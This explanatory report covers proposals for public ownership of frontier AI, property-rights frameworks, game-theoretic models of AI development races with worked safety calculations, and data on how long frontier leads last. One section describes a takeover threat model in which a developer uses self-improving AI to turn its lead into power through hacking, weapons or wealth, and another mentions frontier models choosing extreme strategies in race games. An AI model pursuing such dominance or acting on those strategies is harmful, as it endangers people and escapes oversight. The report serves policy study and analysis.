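# AI as a common good: proposals to take advanced AI out of private ownership, and the race to build it first

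## What it would mean for AI not to be private

A few companies build and own frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some politicians, researchers and church leaders think these systems should belong to everyone, or at least serve everyone, whoever builds them. They have proposed a public shareholding in the companies, a state takeover, an international laboratory, and models that governments build themselves. By the middle of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Donald Trump and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had all spoken in favour of some public stake in AI companies, though they disagreed about its size, as Hajdari reported in *Public ownership of AI?*. The issue is urgent partly because the companies say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and after it superintelligence,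 AI that far surpasses them.

### Who owns a frontier model today

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and a computer that loads them can then answer questions or write programs. The developer owns the file and investors own the developer, but investors do not necessarily have a say in its decisions. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading publicly on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Amazon holds 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board (Financial Express, *Anthropic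 IPO*). Neither special share has any financial value (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic IPO*). At Anthropic, control rights, the power to decide what happens to an asset, are therefore separate from income rights, the right to the money it earns.

OpenAI splits the two differently. A non-profit foundation controls the business, according to the company's *Built to benefit everyone*. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interest. After the 2025 reorganisation, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the business and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which left about 26% for the foundation. Those stakes have probably shrunk, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and began another round in November, according to UNN's *AI giant OpenAI valued at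 $1.25 trillion*.

Besides the weights, the developer holds the code and methods that produced them, its records of how people use the model, and the right to refuse anyone access. The chips often belong to another company. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and that about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces. A government that took over every Anthropic share would thus get the weights, the code and the rental contracts, but Amazon and Google would still own the machines, and the engineers could resign.

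### Five ideas that people confuse

Advocates of public AI mean quite different things by "public", but few would settle for a stock-market listing, which makes a company public in the sense that anyone may buy a share.

The common good is what serves all members of a community together. It is a moral and political idea that doesn't specify who should own anything. Private firms and government ministries can each serve or damage it. The Public AI Network, which campaigns for publicly funded AI, uses the phrase this way in *Public AI* (2024). It makes the common good the aim without prescribing a form, so a utility, a public dataset or a research agency could all qualify.

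Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. The definition doesn't depend on who provides the good, so a private charity can supply a public good, and not everything a government supplies is one.

A commons is a resource that a particular community manages under rules it makes itself. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) traces the modern debate to Garrett Hardin, who argued in 1968 that herders sharing a pasture will ruin it, because each gains the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political economist Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that Hardin had described a pasture without rules. Real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems often had members, monitors and graded penalties, and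 some had lasted for centuries. In Garrido-Merchán's account, a commons differs from both a firm and a regulator mainly in that most of the people affected by its rules can take part in changing them. By that standard, a model that a company posts online for anyone to download is not yet a commons. It is closer to Hardin's open pasture, although use does not degrade the model.

Common heritage of humankind is a status in international law, best known from the deep seabed, under which no state or person may own something, and its benefits are to be shared. Under state ownership, by contrast, one government holds the title. Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company or its assets to the state, as when France took over gas, electricity and coal between 1944 and 1946. Until then, French electricity had been in the hands of roughly 200 generating companies, 100 transport firms and 1,150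 distributors, according to Hajdari. State ownership does not imply public access, since a state can own things, such as nuclear weapons, that its citizens may not use.

### Why a model is only partly a public good

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from the original, but running the model uses electricity and occupies a processor that could be serving someone else. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls weights on their own "inert" and classes frontier models as impure public goods. It compares such a model to a library where the books are free but the catalogue is so vast that ordinary readers cannot find anything without hiring a private guide, so in practice only those who can pay the guide benefit from the books.

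The comparison applies even to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Small models run on a home computer, but large ones need equipment few people have. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) therefore calls for public computing centres where people can run and adapt open models, with special provision for poorer countries. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares the problem to an electricity grid. Using a model does not deplete the knowledge in it, but the computing behind it is scarce, so a public AI utility would need budgets and rules about who goes first.

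The other half of the economist's definition, that nobody can easily shut anyone out, depends on the owner, who can publish the weights or keep them on its own servers and sell answers through a paid connection. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Private or Public*, try to measure how public a model is with an index that averages three scores. The first is *q\** / (*q\** + *Q*), where *Q* is the number of users and *q\** is the number at which the service becomes congested. It is close to 1 when there is ample spare capacity and falls to one half when usage reaches the congestion point. The second is 1 − *E*, where *E* is how far the owner shuts people out. The third is the benefits to outsiders minus the harms to them, divided by the sum of the two.

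On data from 2022 to 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama came first with 0.767 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen second with 0.633, followed by the closed models Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383). This ranking deserves some caution because Zhang and Zhang estimate spare capacity from usage limits and user numbers. That gives Claude 0.98 and Qwen 0.30, although anyone with the hardware can run Qwen privately without slowing down anybody else. The capacity score therefore reflects how busy a service is more than what kind of good the model is. Their openness score is easier to interpret, with 0.30 for all three closed models, 0.75 for Llama and 1.00 for Qwen. Llama scores lower than Qwen because of its licence, which contains restrictions and which Meta can revoke, as Tan and colleagues note. Users of such a model have no right to it, only access for as long as the company is willing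 to give it.

### Property as a bundle of rights

The word "ownership" hides most of these differences. Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom ran into the same trouble with fisheries. In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992) they complained that scholars used "common property" for things that a government owned, things that a community owned and things that nobody owned. Their remedy was to treat property as a bundle of five rights that different people can hold:

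- *Access* is the right to enter the resource.
- *Withdrawal* is the right to take its products, such as fish.
- *Management* is the right to regulate how others use the resource and to improve it.
- *Exclusion* is the right to decide who gets access.
- *Alienation* is the right to sell or lease management or exclusion.

Access and withdrawal let a person act under existing rules, while the other three rights let a person help make the rules. Schlager and Ostrom consider this distinction crucial. They name four positions by how many of the five rights a person holds. The fishing examples below are theirs, and the AI counterparts are only approximate.

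| Position | Rights | Fishing case | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized user | Access, withdrawal | Alaskan salmon fishers with a state permit | A subscriber to a chatbot |
| Claimant | The same, plus management | Net fishers of Jambudwip, India, who agree where nets may go but cannot keep newcomers out | Someone who adapts a downloaded model but cannot decide who else may have it |
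| Proprietor | The same, plus exclusion | Newfoundland villagers who allot cod-trap berths by lottery among locals and cannot sell that power | A public laboratory whose charter forbids it to sell its model |
| Owner | All five | Lobster fishers of Ascension Bay, Mexico, who buy and sell their plots | A company that can sell its model outright |

Schlager and Ostrom also found that full owners were not the only people who invested for the long term. Proprietors often had enough reason to do so, even though they could never sell. This is some evidence against the common claim that nobody will look after what they cannot sell. But a lobster ground is very different from a data centre costing billions of dollars, and it would be unwise to apply the finding to AI without further evidence.

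For companies, the scheme needs to separate use from earnings. Withdrawal covers both for a fisher, whose income comes from catching fish, but a shareholder can collect a model's earnings without using the model. Amazon's position in Anthropic is rather like that of the Alaskan permit holder, who has a valuable claim he can sell but no part in writing the rules.

### Four things that could become public

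"Non-private AI" can mean public control, public income, public access or public permission to build. A proposal may include one of these without the others.

*Control* is the power to decide what a developer trains, how much it tests and when it releases a model. A city that owns its water utility has this kind of power, because the council sets the price and decides when to replace the pipes. Residents still pay their bills, and the utility does not have to make money for the city.

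*Income* is the money that the asset earns. An oil fund is the standard example. Companies pump the oil, and the state collects part of the proceeds and invests them through a sovereign wealth fund, which it owns on behalf of its people. This can make citizens richer without giving them any say over where companies drill. In the bill that Sanders introduced in 2026, half the stock of the largest AI companies is meant to provide both income and control.

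*Access* is the right to use something on fair terms. A public library gives its readers access to books whose copyright belongs to others, but it pays them no dividend. The Public AI Network would make essential AI capabilities available to everyone, free or at cost. A government could do this with its own model or by buying capacity from a private developer. If it bought capacity, the developer would keep control and most of the income.

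*Permission to build* concerns models that do not exist yet. In Alaska, for example, the legislature limited entry to the salmon and herring fisheries in 1973, and a commission has since set the number of permits in each fishery. It can issue more or buy some back, but the boats and the catch remain private. An equivalent for AI would let a public body decide who may train a system above a certain size, or whether anyone may, while the companies kept their shares and profits.

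### The arguments on each side

Advocates of common ownership make four main arguments. The first is that models draw on centuries of writing and decades of public research, so nearly everyone helped produce that knowledge and has a claim on the result. The second is that private control gives a few unelected people power over decisions that affect all of society. The third is that the gains from AI should go to the population at large, especially if AI takes over work people are now paid to do. The fourth is that rivals in a race may neglect safety or take less care because each fears another will finish first. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the companies as locked in an arms race and says there is a strong case for national or international ownership.

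Opponents reply that investors will not put up such sums for systems whose profits they cannot keep. They doubt that governments have the competence to build or run frontier AI, and the Public AI Network itself concedes that states have weakened their own technical capacity for decades. A state that controls the strongest AI might turn it against its own citizens, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends weighing this risk for any project to build advanced AI. A country that restrains its own laboratories may also lose the lead to a foreign rival.

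### Three questions for every proposal

These arguments are stronger for some arrangements than for others, so it helps to compare the proposals and historical precedents using the same questions.

*What becomes public?* A proposal should specify which of the four things would become public, and whether the change covers only the weights or also the chips and staff needed to make much use of them.

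The proposals differ in who would have to agree to them. A government can fund its own model from its budget. Taking shares from unwilling owners requires a statute that survives in court. Giving AI a new status in international law requires the consent of many states, including those that expect to lead in AI.

A public owner might merge the competitors in the race to build advanced AI, slow them down, or become another competitor. Mathematical models can help determine which of these would make an accident less likely, and a good starting point is a simple model of a race in which the first to finish wins outright.

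## A model of a race that the first to finish wins outright

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short mathematical model that many later papers on AI races build on or argue with. They wrote it for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016. They assume that the first truly powerful AI will matter so much that coming second is worth nothing, and work out how much safety each team would give up to be first.

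### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the first AI counts, so the losers' precautions make no difference. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − *s* there is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone.

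A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

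They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, overtake the leader, and get about *s* − *D*. It accepts defeat as long as

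(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

In the paper's result, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D* is larger than *e*. Less careful pairs of choices can also be stable, but only if the second team chooses a safety level at which winning would be worse for it than losing.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the race has an even chance of ending in disaster. The second team's safety is 0.3, just short of overtaking. Its payoff would be 0.3 if it won at that level, and is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it loses, so it has no reason to reduce safety further. If the leader were any more careful, its rival would finish first, and the leader's payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. With the same lead, the leader's safety rises to 1 when enmity is 0.2 and drops to 0.2 when enmity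 is 1.

The *e* in this condition is how badly the second team would take defeat, and it limits how cautious the leader can be. A leader that wants to be careful therefore has a selfish reason to make second place bearable. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on an October 2017 workshop in Tokyo about AI races, reached much the same view without a formal model, concluding that it has to be acceptable to come second, or not to win at all.

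### More teams and more information

To calculate an overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. They compare three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2.

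| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster in every column here. When capabilities are public, this is because extra teams narrow the gap between the top two, and the leader's safety depends on that gap. The average gap is μ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. However, extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

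Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team in that position weighs a certain increase in danger against a small improvement in its odds of winning, and it chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower. When teams know where they stand, those in a close race can see that a small cut in safety would decide it. Publishing everyone's capabilities isn't always worse than letting each team know only its own, though. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

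That finding depends heavily on the assumption that the smallest lead wins the race. If a small lead only improves the odds, publicity can do more good, because some rivals discover that they are far apart. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that those who learn they are far behind may give up the prize, which lowers the risk. He also notes that those who overestimate a rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety.

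Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims, and directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. They are more hesitant about secrecy, which may make a race safer but makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

### What sharing the prize does

Common ownership would change what a company loses by coming second. To see how much this could matter, this report extends the 2013 paper's model by requiring the winner to pass a share *t* of the prize to the loser.

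A safe win is now worth 1 − *t*, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e* + *t*. The second team accepts defeat as long as

(1 − *e* + *t*)*s* ≥ (1 − *t*)(*s* − *D*),

so the leader's safety becomes

*s* = *D*(1 − *t*)/(*e* − 2*t*),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1 or if 2*t* is at least *e*. The share counts twice in the denominator because it makes losing better and winning worse. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8:

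| Share passed to the loser | Leader's safety | Expected payoff to the leader | Expected payoff to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| One third | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

A share of 0.2 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.4, and a share of one third removes the danger. The leader also gains, even after giving up the share, because a disaster would leave it with nothing.

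All this assumes that both teams believe the promise. If each thinks there is a 50% chance that it will be kept, the share of 0.2 works like a share of 0.1 and safety reaches only 0.3. If neither believes it, safety stays at 0.25. The calculation also measures the prize and the enmity in the same units. Money might compensate a company for losing a market, but it is less likely to compensate a government that expects to become militarily subordinate.

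*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) had already added a different kind of sharing to the same model. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give a large part of any enormous profit to good causes. The loser receives nothing directly, so the effect depends on how much the teams value those causes. Bova and colleagues measure this with "donation enmity", which is 0 if a team values the donation as much as its own profit and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies ordinary enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*e*′), where τ is the share pledged and *e*′ is the donation enmity.

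In the example above, a pledge of 0.2 with donation enmity of 0.4 raises safety from 0.25 to about 0.29. Giving the same share to the rival raises it to 0.4. A public fund that pays citizens would be closer to the windfall clause than to sharing with the rival, unless the losing company's owners cared a lot about what the citizens received.

For two firms with enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, Bova and colleagues found that even pledging the entire prize would leave both better off, as long as donation enmity was no more than 0.4. Firms were more willing to sign when the race was more dangerous, and those that later learned their rivals' capabilities rarely wanted to withdraw. The clause would take effect only once every competitor had joined, to stop any firm from holding back while others signed.

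Bova and colleagues' largest concern is enforcing the promise, since a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Their result about staying in the clause covers the period before the race ends, when every team still fears a disaster. Once a team has won safely, it no longer has that fear and faces only the cost of paying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also casts doubt on promises between countries. It argues that hard commitments are probably technically infeasible, and so lists benefit-sharing among the "soft" ones that might build trust.

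### Safety takes time

In the 2013 model, a team can trade speed for safety at a fixed rate. This simplifies how safety research works because, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out, researchers use today's AI systems to study how to make the next ones safe. If developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each one, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

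*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds this delay into a model of a two-player race. Safety rises with the time τ spent on it as 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ were 0.2 a year, for instance, one year would bring safety to 18% and five years to 63%. The paper acknowledges that the model is simplified, with only two identical players who cannot learn faster by spending more. But if safety does need calendar time, a team with a comfortable lead can't buy safety at the end, and a race that starts too fast may be dangerous even if the leader becomes cautious later.

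The second team is also rather passive in the original model, where it threatens to cut corners but never builds anything. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state waits until it has caught up. The danger comes from a capable state that is behind a bitter rival, because it may deploy the technology without catching up or knowing how to limit the risks.

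### Getting caught

The model by Armstrong and colleagues has no authority that could punish a careless team. Han and colleagues began a separate line of work with *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, teams race over many rounds and choose in each one whether to follow safety procedures. Careful teams spend resources on safety, while careless ones move faster but risk a setback, and teams tend to copy whatever has worked for others. Bova and colleagues summarize this work as showing that, without policy incentives, firms often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals.

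*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a version of the game in which a careless team may be caught, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing that round. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each round is worth 4, safety costs 1, careless teams are one and a half times as fast, and the teams divide the market in proportion to speed. Two careful teams get 2 − 1 = 1 each. If one turns careless, it takes three fifths of the market, worth 2.4, and avoids the cost of safety. Ignoring the risk of a setback, the chance of catching it would have to exceed 58% for carelessness to be less profitable than care within the round.

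Real people behave somewhat like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the best predictor of a careless move was the opponent's previous move. Players who were behind also tended to take risks to recover, even when they faced a substantial risk of a private loss. The analyses were exploratory and need repeating, and a game with a small prize is limited evidence of how directors with billions at stake would behave. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same kind of game and adopted more extreme strategies than people did. This may matter if companies let AI systems advise them on strategy.

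### When cooperation pays

The 2013 paper mentions joint projects as a remedy, but its model includes nothing for the teams to exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This bargain can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that has nearly caught up has little to gain from waiting, and a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share.

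Rivals in such a race may face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, or a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Katzke (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, even if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because racing risks a great-power war and loss of control of the system. An article in Time similarly argues that the AI may be the winner of this race, whereas one of the rivals can at least come out ahead in an ordinary arms race.

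*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a fairly hopeful conclusion from a game in which governments either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage in this game has much the same effect as enmity. A country sure of its lead might still race, but neither side can be sure of winning when it is unclear how much capability superintelligence requires, and self-interest can then favour a moratorium. The 15% is an assumption, and a government that believed the true figure was 1% might well choose differently.

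In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models when two self-interested firms would slow down. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed, from a complete pause to the maximum. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the hazard is greater or the firms are more patient. But even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI, both firms may still race because each expects the other to.

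In the 2013 model, ignorance of a rival's progress was a protection. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports from the work of Fudenberg and Koh that when restraint is possible, hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut corners when there is no agreement, but a team that has agreed to restraint needs to know that its rival is keeping to the agreement, which secrecy makes difficult.

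*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the incentive to hurry into three parts: impatience for the benefits, the fact that a disaster harms others besides the firm that causes it, and the contest for the prize. Merging all the companies into one would end the contest, but the merged company could be just as impatient and could still ignore harm to outsiders. A public owner would have more reason to consider that harm, though an elected government has its own reasons for impatience. The paper also cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that a more fragmented industry puts more of a fixed pool of resources into speed. This agrees with the 2013 finding about extra teams.

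### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of racing could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict. In the 2013 model, for example, if speeches and advertisements convince the second team that defeat would be twice as bad, enmity might rise from 0.4 to 0.8. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety would then fall from 0.5 to 0.25, even with no change in anyone's technology. Exaggerating a rival's progress also reduces safety, because it makes the lead look smaller.

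Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how this could happen between countries. Each side sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and each round then serves as evidence that the race was real all along. They also argue that competition in AI is not a race because it has no finish line.

Some people who describe AI development as a race profit from doing so. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article also notes that AI+, China's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI applications through industry. In its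 latest five-year plan, China does promise to explore paths towards general AI, but in cautious terms. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the paper behind the article, uses the phrase "dangerous fiction" for the story of a race for decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good.

The usual reply is that if a race is under way, not talking about it won't stop it. Rosa and colleagues made this point after the Tokyo workshop, in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh both took part, and preferred to speak of managing a race rather than avoiding one. Bova and colleagues accept the worry about language and mostly write "competition", though they still mention a race when discussing the earlier model. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy.

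The objection is strongest against the claim that the American and Chinese governments are racing towards the same goal, since Transformer finds little evidence that the Chinese government is doing so. It is weaker against the claim that American companies are racing each other, since several of them say they are trying to build AGI and compete for the same customers, chips and engineers. For those companies, the model's weakest assumption is probably that only one can win. If a company can come second and still prosper, its enmity should be low, and much of the pressure to cut corners comes from a mistaken belief about what it would lose by not finishing first.

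## Whether being first has paid so far

The belief that whoever builds advanced AI first wins has a weak form and a strong one. In the weak form, a company that gets ahead stays ahead, keeping the best model, the customers and the money to build the next model. In the strong form, the first developer of an AI that improves itself gains a decisive strategic advantage over all others. Nick Bostrom set out the strong form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in days, a single project would probably reach that level alone, because its closest rival would be further behind than that. If the change took decades, several projects would probably reach it at about the same time.

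Which form is true matters to a government that wants AI to serve everyone. If a lead fades within months, a public laboratory could be half a year behind the best companies and still give people most of the benefit. If the strong form is right, a laboratory in second place would achieve very little, and only a public stake in the leader or a halt to the race would help much.

### How a small lead could grow

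Developers already use their models to write and test the code for the next ones. A company with a slightly better model can therefore do slightly better research, which leads to an even better model. Its rival benefits in the same way but from a weaker model, so the gap widens with every round. After enough rounds, the leader does in a week what takes the rival a year, and copying stops helping because anything the rival copies is already obsolete. The leader then turns its technical advantage into power, through hacking, weapons or wealth, before anyone can stop it.

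The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disagree that this is certain. The self-improvement loop can die out if each discovery makes the next one harder, or if some other input, such as chips for experiments, runs short. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that part of a gain may be lost in a real development process, and that a better model takes time to make research more productive. A long delay would give rivals time to copy the leader or hire its staff, so the strong form of the argument requires a loop that is fast as well as powerful.

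### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from dozens of tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and by the middle of 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

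That count somewhat overstates the turnover between companies, because it tracks models, and a company's new model often replaces one of its own at the top. When o1 replaced o1-mini in December 2024, for example, the lead stayed at OpenAI. Globaia, which draws on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories up to November 2026. Many of the leads were also tiny. Between November 2025 and March 2026, Google and OpenAI alternately released models that scored 153, 154, 157 and 158, starting with Google. In Epoch AI's table, less than a third of a point separates Google's Gemini 3 Pro from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide, so some of the 17 changes may be noise. But near ties hardly support the weak form any better than frequent changes do, since a dominant company would be well ahead of the others.

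### How quickly followers catch up

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so once one matches a closed model, the closed model's owner can no longer charge for being the only source of that capability. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up if, given the uncertainty in both scores, it could plausibly be as good. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months, so the four-month figure seems to understate the lag.

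There are other reasons to think the true gap is larger. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public tests, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade their performance and so would make the gap look larger than it is.

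In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking skills between open and closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. It was just under seven months behind on one of the longer simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Soon afterwards, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed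 it significantly below the newest closed models. The latest estimate, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Followers | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open-weight models, July 2026 | Hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Hacking index (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 |
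| Chinese models since 2023 | General capability (Epoch AI) | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These estimates use different tests, so they cannot be combined into a trend. In all of them, however, followers have so far taken months, and rarely as much as a year, to reach the leader's earlier level.

Followers also compete on price. According to the AISI, on the hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28 at list prices. Customers who can wait half a year may get much the same work done for far less.

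### Who has made the money

The lead in revenue has changed hands too. OpenAI started the chatbot business with ChatGPT, and its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic above $65 billion in August, when The Business Times reported just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Six weeks later Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI was near $70 billion. Such a large jump so quickly calls for some caution, and the companies may count revenue differently. But on these figures neither company has stayed ahead for long.

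Cloutier and colleagues also judge that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's growth. Competition from these models could hurt whichever company is ahead, but it has not yet stopped either company from growing.

The weak form holds up better if the winner is a group. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, and most of the recent ones have come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Belonging to this group has been very profitable. Anthropic reached its $1.5 trillion valuation without ever leading alone for a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Second place in this market has been worth more than almost any company in history, which contradicts the 2013 race model's assumption that only one team can win.

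### How strong the loop is

The record of leads is less informative about self-improvement, which needs a different kind of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to measure it. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × research gained from better AI × AI gained from better algorithms

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without further growth in staff or computing power. If it is below 1, the loop helps but cannot keep accelerating by itself.

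The first number compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. The third number is about 6.5, because making algorithms three times as efficient adds about 7 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

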